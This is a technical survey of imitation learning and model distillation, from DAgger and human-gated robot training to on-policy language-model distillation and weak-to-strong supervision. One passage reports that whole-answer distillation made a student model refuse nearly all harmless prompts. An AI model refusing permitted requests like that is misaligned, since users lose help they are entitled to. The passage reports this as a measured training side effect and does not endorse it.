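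Even a small $u$ doesn't guarantee an advantage over cloning with log loss. Foster and colleagues constructed a two-state task with $u=1$ in which no method, even one that questions the teacher, improves on cloning's dependence on task length and the number of rollouts. They caution that the result may not account for practical complications, such as a student that can't represent its teacher.

Their comparison counts whole rollouts, while Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labeled states. Their variant of DAgger asks the teacher to label one randomly chosen state per rollout and updates the student immediately. Its guarantee beats the one for cloning as long as labeling a state takes much less than $R/u$ times the effort of demonstrating one step, where total reward lies between 0 and $R$ and a single mistake loses at most $u$. If $R$ is 1,000 and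 $u$ is 10, the break-even point is a label that takes about as much effort as 100 demonstrated steps. On several of four simulated robot-control tasks, the variant matched or beat cloning with half as many labels.

### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting problem, with simple linear models as students. In the kart-racing game Super Tux Kart, the student steered at a fixed speed from a shrunken image of the screen, and a human player supplied the correct steering. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Each of 20 training rounds added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples. Adding more laps of the human's own driving did not improve a student trained only on those laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and included few recoveries. With DAgger, the student almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after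 15. A student trained with SMILe, an earlier method that adds each new student to a random mixture of the old ones, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, and the student chose which of four buttons to press. Each round added 5,000 examples from randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The cloned student often got stuck against obstacles because the teacher always jumped from some distance away and never showed what to do right next to one. DAgger's students reached those positions, received labels for them and learned to get free. They traveled 2,980 units on average when the teacher acted only in the first round, and 3,030 when its share of the actions halved each round. The difference is small, and may be because some early students got stuck and filled the training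 data with copies of the same state, when an occasional action from the teacher would have freed them.

The handwriting data had about 6,600 words. The student read each word one letter at a time, using its guess for the previous letter to help identify the next. A model that ignored the previous letter got 82% of letters right. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger, which trained with the student's own guesses for that letter, reached 85.5%. The gain is modest, as expected when a wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input.

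These experiments also give some evidence for keeping old data. SEARN, another earlier method, has a setting in which each new policy completely replaces the last and learns only from its predecessor's runs. With this setting, SEARN was unstable in Super Mario Bros. but did about as well as DAgger on handwriting.

### Students that crash and people who only watch

DAgger is harder to use on a real drone than in a video game, because crashes do damage and a person, rather than a planning program, has to label the states. In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) used it to train a small drone to fly between trees. A pilot moved a joystick to label what the drone should have done, but the joystick did not control the drone. Without feedback, the pilot tended to turn too sharply, and the labels came late when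 the drone swerved unexpectedly. The researchers added a line on the screen that showed where each command would lead, and let the pilot label recordings at a third of their original speed. They also let the pilot take over before a crash, so the pool lacked the most dangerous states, and the guarantee holds only if some student can avoid them. After three rounds, the drone flew about 50 meters between failures in a park and 40 meters in dense forest, where the pilot managed about 80. Many of the remaining failures involved trees outside the camera's narrow view, which better labels could not have fixed.

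Laskey and colleagues measured how well people label when they are not in control. Ten students at Berkeley taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more demonstrations and, separately, watched 40 of the robot's own attempts at half speed and corrected them with a mouse. Policies trained with the extra demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with 40% for those trained with the corrections. When five of the participants tried to reproduce their own controller movements with the mouse, the correlation was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extending the arm. Poor labels may not explain the whole gap, because the robot's attempts also led to states that needed more complicated maneuvers.

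### Letting the human take over

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), short for human-gated DAgger, changed DAgger to let the teacher decide when to act. The student drives the car until the person watching judges that it is getting into danger. The person then takes full control, steers back to safety and returns control to the student. Only the person's actions during these recoveries go into the pool. The person can feel how the car responds, as in an ordinary demonstration, but starts from a state that the student's mistakes produced.

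However, a mistake that doesn't alarm the person gets no label. The pool therefore no longer samples all of the student's states, and the no-regret argument above doesn't apply directly. Kelly and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for tasks in which people can't recognize danger and react quickly.

Kelly and colleagues compared the methods on a two-lane road with parked cars to weave between. Every student started from 10,000 examples of human driving, and each method then added at most 2,000 labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the others, while DAgger became unstable in later rounds. By then the student was in control most of the time, and they suspect that the human labels had become worse. They also tested the students in a real car with simulated obstacles. The cloned student collided once and left the road six times, DAgger's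 student collided once and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's student did neither. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence, since the test used only five arrangements of obstacles.

More recent experiments give stronger support. *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) used HG-DAgger on eight robot tasks, six of them with real robots, including preparing breakfast bowls and packing books into storage. It compared 100 more demonstrations with 100 runs in which a person could take over to correct the robot. Average success rose from 25.6% to 58.3% with the demonstrations and to 93.9% with the corrections. In one simulated task, opening a fridge and picking up a radio, extra demonstrations lowered success from 39.6% to 30.4%, while corrections raised it to 90%. The two sets may have taken different amounts of effort, however. Time under human control fell by 72% over four rounds, but someone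 still had to watch every run, and the study did not measure that time.

Most of the gain came from the corrections rather than from retraining between rounds. On the two simulated tasks, 100 corrected runs of the original student gave 89.2% and 80.0% success, compared with 92.8% and 90.0% when the same number was spread over four rounds. Training only on the teacher's actions also mattered. When Ai and colleagues also included the student's own uncorrected actions, success at picking up and placing strawberries ended at 10.8%, though on the fridge task it was still 88.0%.

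Robots still struggle with mistakes that block the rest of a task. In *Recova* (2026), training with DAgger raised a robot's average success rate from 23.8% to 77.5%, and adding separate skills for recovering from failures raised it to 87.5%. The recovery skills helped most in stacking rings and packing a pencil box, where one misplaced object can block every later step. Success on each of these tasks rose by 15 percentage points.

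## Distilling language models on the teacher's text or the student's

Developers of language models have the same choice as roboticists. They can train the student on text that the teacher wrote, which is behavioral cloning and is called *off-policy distillation*. Or they can let the student write and have the teacher supply the targets, as DAgger does. This is *on-policy distillation*, and it requires the student to keep producing new text throughout training. Whether it is worth the extra work depends largely on how much the student and teacher differ, and on how well the developer has tuned off-policy distillation.

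### Three objectives

Let $y$ be an answer to a prompt, $y_t$ its $t$-th token, and $s_t$ the state just before that token. The teacher's next-token probabilities in that state are $\pi^*(\cdot\mid s_t)$, and the student's are $\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)$.

The simplest objective is fine-tuning on the teacher's text:

$$L_{\text{text}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\Big[\sum_t-\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

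The teacher writes the prefix, and the student is trained to predict the one token that the teacher wrote next. The developer needs only the teacher's text, so this works even with a commercial model whose owner keeps its probabilities private.

A richer objective uses the same text, but its target is the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary. It measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical:

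$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)},\qquad L_{\text{full}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\Big[\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The teacher again writes the prefix and supplies the target. This is the *forward* KL because the teacher's distribution comes first. $L_{\text{text}}$ and $L_{\text{full}}$ differ only by a constant when averaged over the teacher's text, so with unlimited text and a perfect optimizer they would produce the same student. A finite text holds less information than the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher would write some word 30% of the time in a given state, a single recorded answer shows only whether it wrote that word this time.

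On-policy distillation takes the text from the student:

$$L_{\text{on}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

Now the student generates the prefix and the teacher supplies the target. This is the *reverse* KL because the student's distribution comes first. Each update usually treats the student's text as fixed and adjusts only the next-token probabilities along it.

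In the earlier multiplication example, the two off-policy objectives give the student no target after it writes 350 instead of 340. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own answers, some of which contain 350, and uses the teacher's next-token probabilities as the target after that mistake, even if the teacher handles such text poorly.

Wang, Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, express exposure bias as a number. Let $\ell(s,\pi)$ be the forward KL in state $s$. Then

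$$\mathrm{EB}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi}}[\ell(s,\pi)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s,\pi)],$$

the student's mismatch on its own prefixes minus its mismatch on the teacher's. Off-policy training lowers the second average and relies on the difference staying small.

$L_{\text{on}}$ differs from $L_{\text{full}}$ in which model generates the prefix and in the direction of the KL. A developer can choose these separately, for instance by using forward KL on the student's text. Many comparisons change both at once, which makes it hard to tell which change produced a gain.

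### What each direction of KL penalizes

Suppose only three tokens are possible in some state. The table gives the teacher's probabilities and those of two imperfect students, with the KL in natural-log units.

| | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.5 | 0.499 | 0.001 | | |
| Student X | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.75 | 0.68 |
| Student Y | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.88 |

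For student Y, the forward KL is

$$0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.4}+0.499\ln\tfrac{0.499}{0.4}+0.001\ln\tfrac{0.001}{0.2}\approx0.112+0.110-0.005=0.22,$$

and the reverse KL is

$$0.4\ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.5}+0.4\ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.499}+0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.001}\approx-0.089-0.088+1.060=0.88.$$

Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so C adds little to Y's penalty, although Y writes it 200 times as often as the teacher does. If C were the first word of a dangerous answer, Y would be a much worse student than X but would still get the better score. *DistillLens* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that forward KL can ignore overestimates of unlikely tokens. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so C accounts for nearly all of Y's penalty, while X is penalized little for giving B almost no probability.

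Both divergences reach zero only when the student matches the teacher, so the direction matters when the student lacks the capacity to match or when training stops early. It also affects how fast the student learns. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, compare how strongly each direction changes the student's score for a token $a$ in a given state. With forward KL, the push is proportional to $\pi^*(a)-\pi(a)$. With reverse KL, it is proportional to

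$$\pi(a)\Big[\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi(a)}+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\Big].$$

For student X and the missing token B, these are 0.498 under forward KL and 0.007 under reverse KL, so forward KL pushes B up about 70 times as strongly. For student Y and the unwanted token C, they are −0.199 and −0.883, so reverse KL pushes C down more than four times as strongly.

Strauss and colleagues proved, for a simplified student whose scores can change independently, that the time needed to raise an unlikely token's probability with forward KL grows only with the logarithm of the initial $1/\pi(a)$. With reverse KL, it grows roughly as a power of $1/\pi(a)$, though the exponent in the proof is small when the vocabulary is large. They then taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use Python interfaces released after the model. All the students trained on their own text. Students trained with forward KL, or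 an equal mixture of the two, soon named the right interface as often as the teacher, while those trained with reverse KL took much longer. On tasks where the student was already fairly competent, reverse KL did as well or better.

Summing over a whole vocabulary at every token takes a lot of memory when answers are long, so developers often score only the token the student wrote, with a reward of $\ln\pi^*(a)-\ln\pi(a)$. Student Y would get about +0.22 for writing A or B and −5.30 for C. Its average reward would be −0.88, the negative of the reverse KL. Student X would get +6.2 for writing B, but it writes B only once in a thousand tries.

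These single-token rewards have no lower limit. In *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that extreme penalties make training unstable when the teacher assigns the student's text a very low probability. In one test, ordinary on-policy distillation raised a student's average on three mathematics benchmarks from 41.3 to 46.8. Switching to forward KL for the troublesome tokens, computed over only the teacher's most likely choices, raised the average to 49.0. But when the same truncated forward KL was applied to every token, the student scored only 1.4. Xing and colleagues attribute this to leaving the teacher's less likely choices out of the sum, which distorts the updates.

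### From scheduled sampling to on-policy distillation

In 2015 Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling, which sometimes replaces a token in the training prefix with the model's own guess, but keeps the next token of the original text as the target. A student that wrote 350 instead of 340 would still learn to finish with 408, the answer that follows from 340. In 2016 Kim and Rush used sequence-level distillation to train small translation models on a large model's output. This is the first of the three objectives, and it does not train the student on its own prefixes.

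MiniLLM and GKD (Generalized Knowledge Distillation), both from 2023, had the teacher score text that the student wrote, as DAgger had done for actions. MiniLLM minimizes the reverse KL between the two models' distributions over complete answers. GKD compares their next-token distributions at each state and leaves the choice of divergence open. When GKD uses reverse KL, the two losses have the same value, because the KL between complete answers is the sum of the token-level terms in $L_{\text{on}}$. But the updates differ, because MiniLLM's also accounts for how each token changes the states that follow.

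Strauss and colleagues found that whole-answer training can teach the student to avoid places where it still has something to learn. In their example, the student chooses A or B fifteen times and succeeds only with fifteen A's. The teacher chooses B one time in 10,000, but if its first choice is B, it chooses at random from then on. A new student always chooses at random. If the first choice is B, the student and teacher already agree about every later choice, so the average log ratio is about 8.5, all of it from the first choice. If the first choice is A, they disagree at each of the 14 remaining steps, and the average is about 54. Whole-answer training therefore pushes the student to start with B. A small transformer trained this way learned to do so, and it corrected the mistake only after it had matched the teacher at the later steps. With token-level training, it learned right away to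 start with A.

The same thing happened with refusals when Strauss and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 6,000 prompts, half of them harmful. The 8-billion-parameter teacher refused 17.5% of the harmless ones. Whole-answer training made the student refuse nearly all of the harmless prompts, while token-level training moved its refusal rates toward the teacher's. Refusals are short and formulaic, so two models easily continue one the same way, whereas their helpful answers can differ in many more places. The effect can also be useful if the text on which the models agree leads to a correct answer by an easier route.

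### The case for on-policy distillation

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, estimated how much computation the token-level method saves. The student, an open model with 8 billion parameters called Qwen3-8B-Base, reached 60% on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, after fine-tuning on a teacher's answers to 400,000 prompts. On-policy distillation then raised its score to 70% in about 150 updates, using around 77,000 prompts. Fine-tuning alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%, extrapolating from its earlier results. On that estimate, on-policy distillation would take about one-ninth as much computation as fine-tuning if the teacher's text already exists, and one-thirtieth if the developer has to generate it.

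Nobody ran the comparison at 2 million prompts, so both ratios depend on the trend continuing that far. The two stages also used different teachers. QwQ-32B wrote the text for fine-tuning, and Qwen3-8B scored the student's text, although the compute estimate is based on a 32-billion-parameter scorer.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the method that Thinking Machines Lab set out to reproduce. The Qwen team trained its smaller models first on teacher text and then on their own text, with a larger model supplying the target probabilities. After the first stage, a student scored 55.0% on AIME'24. Starting from that student, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% using 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% using 1,800. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the student's score rose from 55.6% to 61.3% with reinforcement learning and to 63.3%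 with distillation.

Fine-tuning on teacher text first makes sense because reverse KL adds missing tokens slowly. The fine-tuning makes the teacher's way of answering reasonably likely, and on-policy training then refines it. But the team compared distillation with reinforcement learning, which gives one reward for a whole answer instead of one per token. That comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from letting the student write the prefixes.

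Thinking Machines Lab also trained a base model by reinforcement learning and then distilled the result back into the original base model. Distillation reached the teacher's score in under 10 updates, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and used an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. In a variant, the student approximately matched the teacher on AIME'24 after training on 5,120 attempts at a single calculus problem. This suggests that when the teacher is derived from the student, training on attempts at one prompt can change behavior on many others.

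In another experiment, the teacher was an earlier version of the student. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher brought the instruction-following score back up to 83%, and the document score rose further, to 41%.

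Fine-tuning can make a model worse even when the model wrote the training text. Qwen3-32B became worse at following instructions after training on a fixed set of its own answers. Thinking Machines Lab suggests that each batch is a slightly unrepresentative sample of the model's writing, so each update changes the model a little. After enough updates, the fixed text is no longer what the model would write. On-policy distillation avoids this because the student keeps writing new text while the teacher stays the same.

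### When tuned off-policy methods do as well

Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, tested whether the advantage remains when both approaches are carefully tuned. For each of two sets of tasks, they used reinforcement learning to train three specialist teachers from one base model, then combined the teachers' skills in a student that started from the same base. The first set was mathematics, instruction-following and database queries. The second was database queries, online shopping and household chores in a text game, all of which take many turns. Besides the three objectives above, they tested a hybrid in which the student writes its current reply after a recorded history from the teacher.

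With Qwen3-8B, all four methods recovered between 96.9% and 99.3% of the teachers' improvement over the base model. No method was consistently ahead across four base models with up to 8 billion parameters. On the first set of skills, on-policy distillation took 383 GPU-hours and fine-tuning on teacher text took 26. On the second set, they took 416 and 18. Most of the time for on-policy distillation went into generating the student's text. These totals exclude the time to generate the teacher's text, which a developer can generate once and reuse across training runs. On tasks outside the teachers' specialties, the on-policy students lost 2.5 points on average and the fine-tuned students lost 3.6.

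The best learning rates for the off-policy methods were typically several times higher than those for the on-policy ones, so using the same rate for both would have put one at a disadvantage. Changing the learning rate alone shifted fine-tuning's validation score by up to 11.3 points. Keeping only the teacher's successful attempts improved recovery by 6.5 to 7 points for fine-tuning, but by at most 1.6 for on-policy distillation.

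Xie and colleagues also reran comparisons from four published studies. Open-MOPD merges specialist models, SKD trains on grade-school mathematics, TCOD uses household tasks in a text game, and ReOPD covers mathematics with a Python tool. The table shows on-policy distillation's lead in points, first as published and then in the rerun, which compared it with fine-tuning on successful teacher answers at a tuned learning rate.

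| Study | Published lead | Lead in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Open-MOPD | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| SKD | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| TCOD | 34.3 | 2.8 |
| ReOPD | 6.0 | 0.1 |

TCOD reported a score of 28.8% for fine-tuning, but Xie and colleagues got 65.7% when they reran it, even before tuning its settings. Their rerun trained on every action the teacher took. The framework's default trains only on the last message of each dialogue, which leaves out most of the states the teacher visited. Three of the four reruns used settings chosen on the same benchmarks they report, which may inflate the scores. On-policy distillation stayed slightly ahead of fine-tuning in all four.

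An appendix to the study explains how off-policy training can do so well despite exposure bias. Summed over an answer, $L_{\text{full}}$ equals the KL between the teacher's and the student's distributions over whole rollouts. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, then limits the difference in their success rates:

$$\big|\Pr\nolimits_{\pi^*}(\text{success})-\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\text{success})\big|\le\sqrt{L_{\text{full}}/2}.$$

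The same bound holds with $L_{\text{on}}$ in place of $L_{\text{full}}$. As in Foster and colleagues' theorem, the bound has no extra factor for length, because the loss already covers the whole rollout. If the loss is 0.02 per rollout, the success rates differ by at most 10 percentage points. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, that is an average loss of only 0.00002 per token.

Such a close match is at least possible here, since each teacher has the student's architecture and the student could in principle copy it exactly. A common starting point also makes the direction of the KL matter less. If the two models' probabilities for every token in a state are within a factor of $e^m$ of each other, their forward and reverse KL are within that factor of each other too. For $m=0.1$, the two KLs differ by at most about 11%. The models were much further apart in the three-token example, where student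 X gave B 1/499 of the probability the teacher did. The bounds don't strictly apply to the filtered text in the experiments, because the teacher's successful answers follow a different distribution from its answers as a whole.

The two methods' results differed when Xie and colleagues used teachers with 8 billion parameters to train a student with 1.7 billion. On the three many-turn tasks, fine-tuning recovered 99.3% of the teachers' gain and on-policy distillation recovered 73.3%, but the fine-tuned student lost 14.8 points on other tasks while the on-policy student lost 3.3. On the first set of skills, fine-tuning recovered 92.5% of the gain and lost 9.2 points on other tasks, while on-policy distillation recovered 77.4% and lost 2.3 points. A developer who tested only the skills being taught would choose fine-tuning and miss most of the loss on other tasks.

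*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identifies two conditions for on-policy distillation to succeed. The student and teacher must reason in compatible ways, and the teacher must have abilities beyond what the student met in its own training, not just a higher benchmark score. The weaker recovery with larger teachers is consistent with the first condition.

### Steps where the exact token matters

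Wang and colleagues found another way to improve off-policy training, this time with students smaller than their teachers. They added the loss on the teacher's sampled token to the loss on its full distribution. This worked better than using the full distribution alone, which is surprising because the sampled token seems to add no information. The student matched the teacher slightly worse on the teacher's text, but exposure bias fell by more than this mismatch rose, so the match improved on text the student wrote.

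Their explanation divides states into *bridges*, where one wrong token can spoil the rest of the text, and *gardens*, where many tokens would work. Replacing a plus sign with a minus sign in a derivation is a mistake on a bridge, while writing "great" for "excellent" is harmless. To measure the difference, they imagine forcing one token in a state and letting the teacher write everything else. Each forced token may raise the student's average mismatch with the teacher over the resulting text, and the state is a bridge if these increases add up to a large total across the possible tokens. The multiplication would contain a bridge if, after 350 was forced, the student matched the teacher poorly on everything that followed.

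Training on a single token helps where few next tokens are acceptable, because it concentrates the student's probability on a safe choice, while training on the full distribution preserves variety where many are acceptable. This depends on limited data and limited capacity, since with unlimited text the two losses would favor the same student. Wang and colleagues adjusted the mixture of the two losses to the state and tested this method on seven main teacher-student pairs, including a 7-billion-parameter teacher with a 3-billion-parameter student. It outperformed their on-policy baselines with about a tenth of the training compute. These students probably couldn't copy their teachers exactly, so shared weights can't explain the result as they might in Xie and colleagues' study. The size of the improvement still depends on how well the baselines were tuned.

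### Compressed copies

A quantized model is a compressed copy meant to behave just like the original. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* compressed four small models from 16 bits per weight to about 2.8 and 1.9. After simple rounding, the models could solve almost no mathematics or programming problems. Distillation on a fixed body of text then restored 82% of the original performance on short questions, but only 35% on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems.

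The short questions required no writing, because the test compared the probabilities of given answers. Among the Qwen3 models, recovery fell as answers got longer, from 56% on problems that took the original about 130 tokens to 27% at 410 tokens and 16% at 3,200. The longer problems were also harder, so length may not be the only cause, but the way the models failed points to exposure bias. On MATH-500, the smallest model at 2.8 bits started out much like the original and drifted away as it wrote. It reached the length limit in 95% of its answers and ended 70% of them in a repeating loop, compared with 27% and 12% for the original.

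Training the compressed models on their own text for a few hundred updates, with an uncompressed teacher scoring each token, doubled their average recovery on MATH-500 to 70%. The share of the smallest model's answers that contained loops fell from 70% to 17%. For one model with 4 billion parameters, this stage took 57 GPU-hours, compared with 820 for the earlier distillation on fixed text. It could not have replaced the earlier stage, because the text produced by a model that has only been rounded is too poor to be worth scoring.

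The study also tested whether more off-policy training would have worked as well. Two of the models continued training from the same checkpoints on teacher-written answers to the same prompts, for the same number of updates. On-policy training scored higher in all 16 comparisons. On MATH-500, the 1.7-billion-parameter model at 2.8 bits reached 45.6% with on-policy training and 23.2% with off-policy training. Doubling or tripling the off-policy training in mathematics brought essentially no further gain. However, only the on-policy models also received rewards for correct answers and working code, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the teacher's scores on student text.

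## Teachers that are wrong about the states the student reaches

DAgger and on-policy distillation query the teacher in states the student has reached, which helps only if the teacher's answers there are good. Human teachers often label badly when they are watching instead of steering. A language-model teacher normally continues its own text, but in on-policy distillation it has to continue an unfinished answer from a weaker model. That answer may contain a wrong number, a muddled argument or an unfamiliar way of setting out the work, so it can be well outside the teacher's usual state distribution.

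The teacher would write 408 if it worked out 17 × 24 from scratch. But if the student has already written that 17 × 20 is 350, the teacher's most likely continuation may be to add 68 and report 418, because that follows from the text so far. On-policy distillation would then train the student to carry its mistake through to the final answer.

### Measuring the teacher on student text

In *Meet Students Where They Are*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cut off students' answers to competition mathematics problems partway and let the teacher finish them. They call the share of these joint answers that reach the correct result *recovery accuracy*. The mixed policy $\pi_{1:t}$ in the proof of DAgger's bound also has the student act first and the teacher take over, so recovery accuracy shows how well the teacher can still recover from the student's mistakes.

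The table shows two teachers' accuracy in percent, before and after a training step that Zhang and colleagues propose. The last column shows the student's accuracy, which is roughly what it would score by finishing its own cut-off answers.

| Share of student's answer kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | Student alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.0 | 32.8 | 28.9 | 24.8 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
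| Qwen3-4B, adapted | 54.4 | 50.5 | 49.9 | 48.6 | 47.7 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 46.6 | 40.3 | 37.1 | 37.7 | 36.5 | 29.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, adapted | 49.1 | 44.8 | 43.4 | 44.3 | 43.8 | 29.6 |

When starting a problem from scratch, the original Qwen3-4B leads its student by 48.5 points. When it continues from the first quarter of the student's answer, it loses more than half of that lead, and at 90% the lead is under 10 points. Some of the drop may come from the length of the text or the difficulty of continuing any partial solution. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the teachers on equally long pieces of their own answers, which would have separated these effects from the effect of the student's text.

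Adapting a teacher starts with one student answer for each training problem, cut at a random point. The teacher continues from there, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the final result is correct. The update covers only the tokens that the teacher wrote, so the teacher learns to reach correct results from the student's partial answers without learning to write like the student. The student then trains by ordinary on-policy distillation, with the adapted teacher held fixed.

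Distillation from the original Qwen3-4B raised its student's average on five competition sets from 12.5% to 31.5%. With the adapted teacher, the student reached 35.3%, although this teacher had become worse at solving problems from scratch. A teacher given the same amount of reinforcement learning on fresh problems brought the student to only 32.0%, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. In the DeepSeek pair, ordinary distillation raised the student only from 29.6% to 30.2%. The student reached 32.4% with the teacher trained further on fresh problems and 33.2% with the adapted teacher. A third pair gained 0.8 points, which is too small a difference to rely on when each result comes from a single training run. The teachers had at most 7 billion parameters, and every problem had an answer that software could check. Open-ended writing has no such check to supply the reward for adapting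 a teacher.

A teacher can also misjudge complete answers. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) sampled students' answers to the same prompt and compared the distillation penalties for right and wrong ones. The wrong answer had the smaller penalty on 22% to 39% of mathematics prompts, depending on the models and the test, and on 28% to 66% of general-knowledge prompts. Larger teachers were not reliably better. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the wrong answer had the smaller penalty on 60% of prompts with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and 66% with a 32-billion-parameter one. The penalty is a sum over tokens, so differences in length may account for some of these cases, but training on the penalties still favors the wrong answer.

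### Going back to before the mistake

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, call the teacher's difficulty with student text *reversed exposure bias*. They found that a teacher's next-token probabilities on student text differ more from those on its own text as the text gets longer. They also point out that the student gives its own tokens higher probability than the teacher does, but this doesn't show that the teacher is wrong, because the average gap in log-probability is the reverse KL, which is positive whenever the two models differ.

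Their remedy, MOTAB, avoids having the teacher continue from a bad state. The student solves a problem step by step, and each step's score is the geometric mean of the probabilities the teacher assigns to its tokens. The student continues until a score falls below a threshold, which is lower where the teacher is uncertain about the next step, because several routes may work there. The method then finds the step at which the score fell most sharply, and the teacher writes a new continuation from just before it.

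Suppose the student splits 17 × 24 into 17 × 20 and 17 × 4 (score 0.8), writes that 17 × 20 is 350 (0.35), and then adds 68 to get 418 (0.25). With a threshold of 0.3, only the last step triggers a correction, but the score fell most at the second step, so the teacher resumes after the first step and gets 408. The training text consists of all three student steps, a word such as "However", and the teacher's correct continuation. This gives the student an example of abandoning its own mistake without requiring the teacher to continue from 350.

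A student with 4 billion parameters averaged 66.6% on mathematics tests after training on such text from Qwen3-32B. The best competing method, in which the teacher replaces a rejected step on the spot, reached 59.4%. With gpt-oss-120b as the teacher, the lead was 2.5 points. In a test with smaller models, MOTAB scored about the same as on-policy distillation (33.8% against 32.9% on AIME'24, and 79.0% against 79.2% on MATH-500), but it needs less memory. Turning off the backtracking lowered the 4-billion-parameter student's score on AIME'24 from 34.2% to 30.8%, a difference of eight answers out of 240.

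Xing and colleagues keep on-policy distillation but limit where the student relies on the usual reward. They trust a token $a$ with probability

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)},\,1\right).$$

For student Y in the earlier three-token example, this means always trusting A and B, and trusting C only 0.5% of the time. For untrusted tokens, the method uses the truncated forward KL. Early in training, the student also starts from beginnings that the teacher wrote, which shrink to nothing by the end of training. In one comparison across seven benchmarks, the full method averaged 51.7% and ordinary on-policy distillation 48.3%. However, the rule detects disagreement between the models, not error, so if both predict 418 after 350, it trusts that token completely even if it is wrong.

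### Teachers less capable than their students

In *weak-to-strong supervision*, the student is more capable than the teacher, and the teacher may be wrong even on ordinary inputs. Researchers study it because future AI systems may produce work that people can't judge, such as a million lines of complicated code. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied a stand-in for this problem, using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. They also trained the large model on correct labels to find the best performance it could reach. The inputs came from a fixed dataset, so the student's mistakes did not change what it saw next.

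Their measure, the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), is

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}} .$$

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student that scores 60% before training, learns from a teacher that scores 70%, and ends at 75%. If correct labels would have brought it to 85%, then

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{75-70}{85-70}=\frac13 .$$

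PGR is 0 when the student does no better than its teacher and 1 when the student reaches its own ceiling. *Great Models Think Alike* attributes the student's gain to complementary knowledge, meaning the student already had some that the teacher lacked.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that differed by up to seven orders of magnitude in training compute. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, PGR could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest teachers. In reward modeling, where a model learns to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. This is the closest of the three kinds of task to alignment work, because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

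### Copying the teacher's mistakes or getting past them

A student that fitted the teacher's labels perfectly would reproduce every mistake and be no more accurate than the teacher. Burns and colleagues' students copied many of their teachers' mistakes. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, which can happen even when the student is more accurate than the teacher. Suppose a teacher gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and the student gets 68 of those right along with 7 of the other 30. The student's accuracy is 75%, but it agrees with the teacher on 91 questions, because both got 68 right and the student copied 23 of the teacher's 30 mistakes.

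More training could make the student copy more of the teacher's mistakes. When the teacher was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit them.

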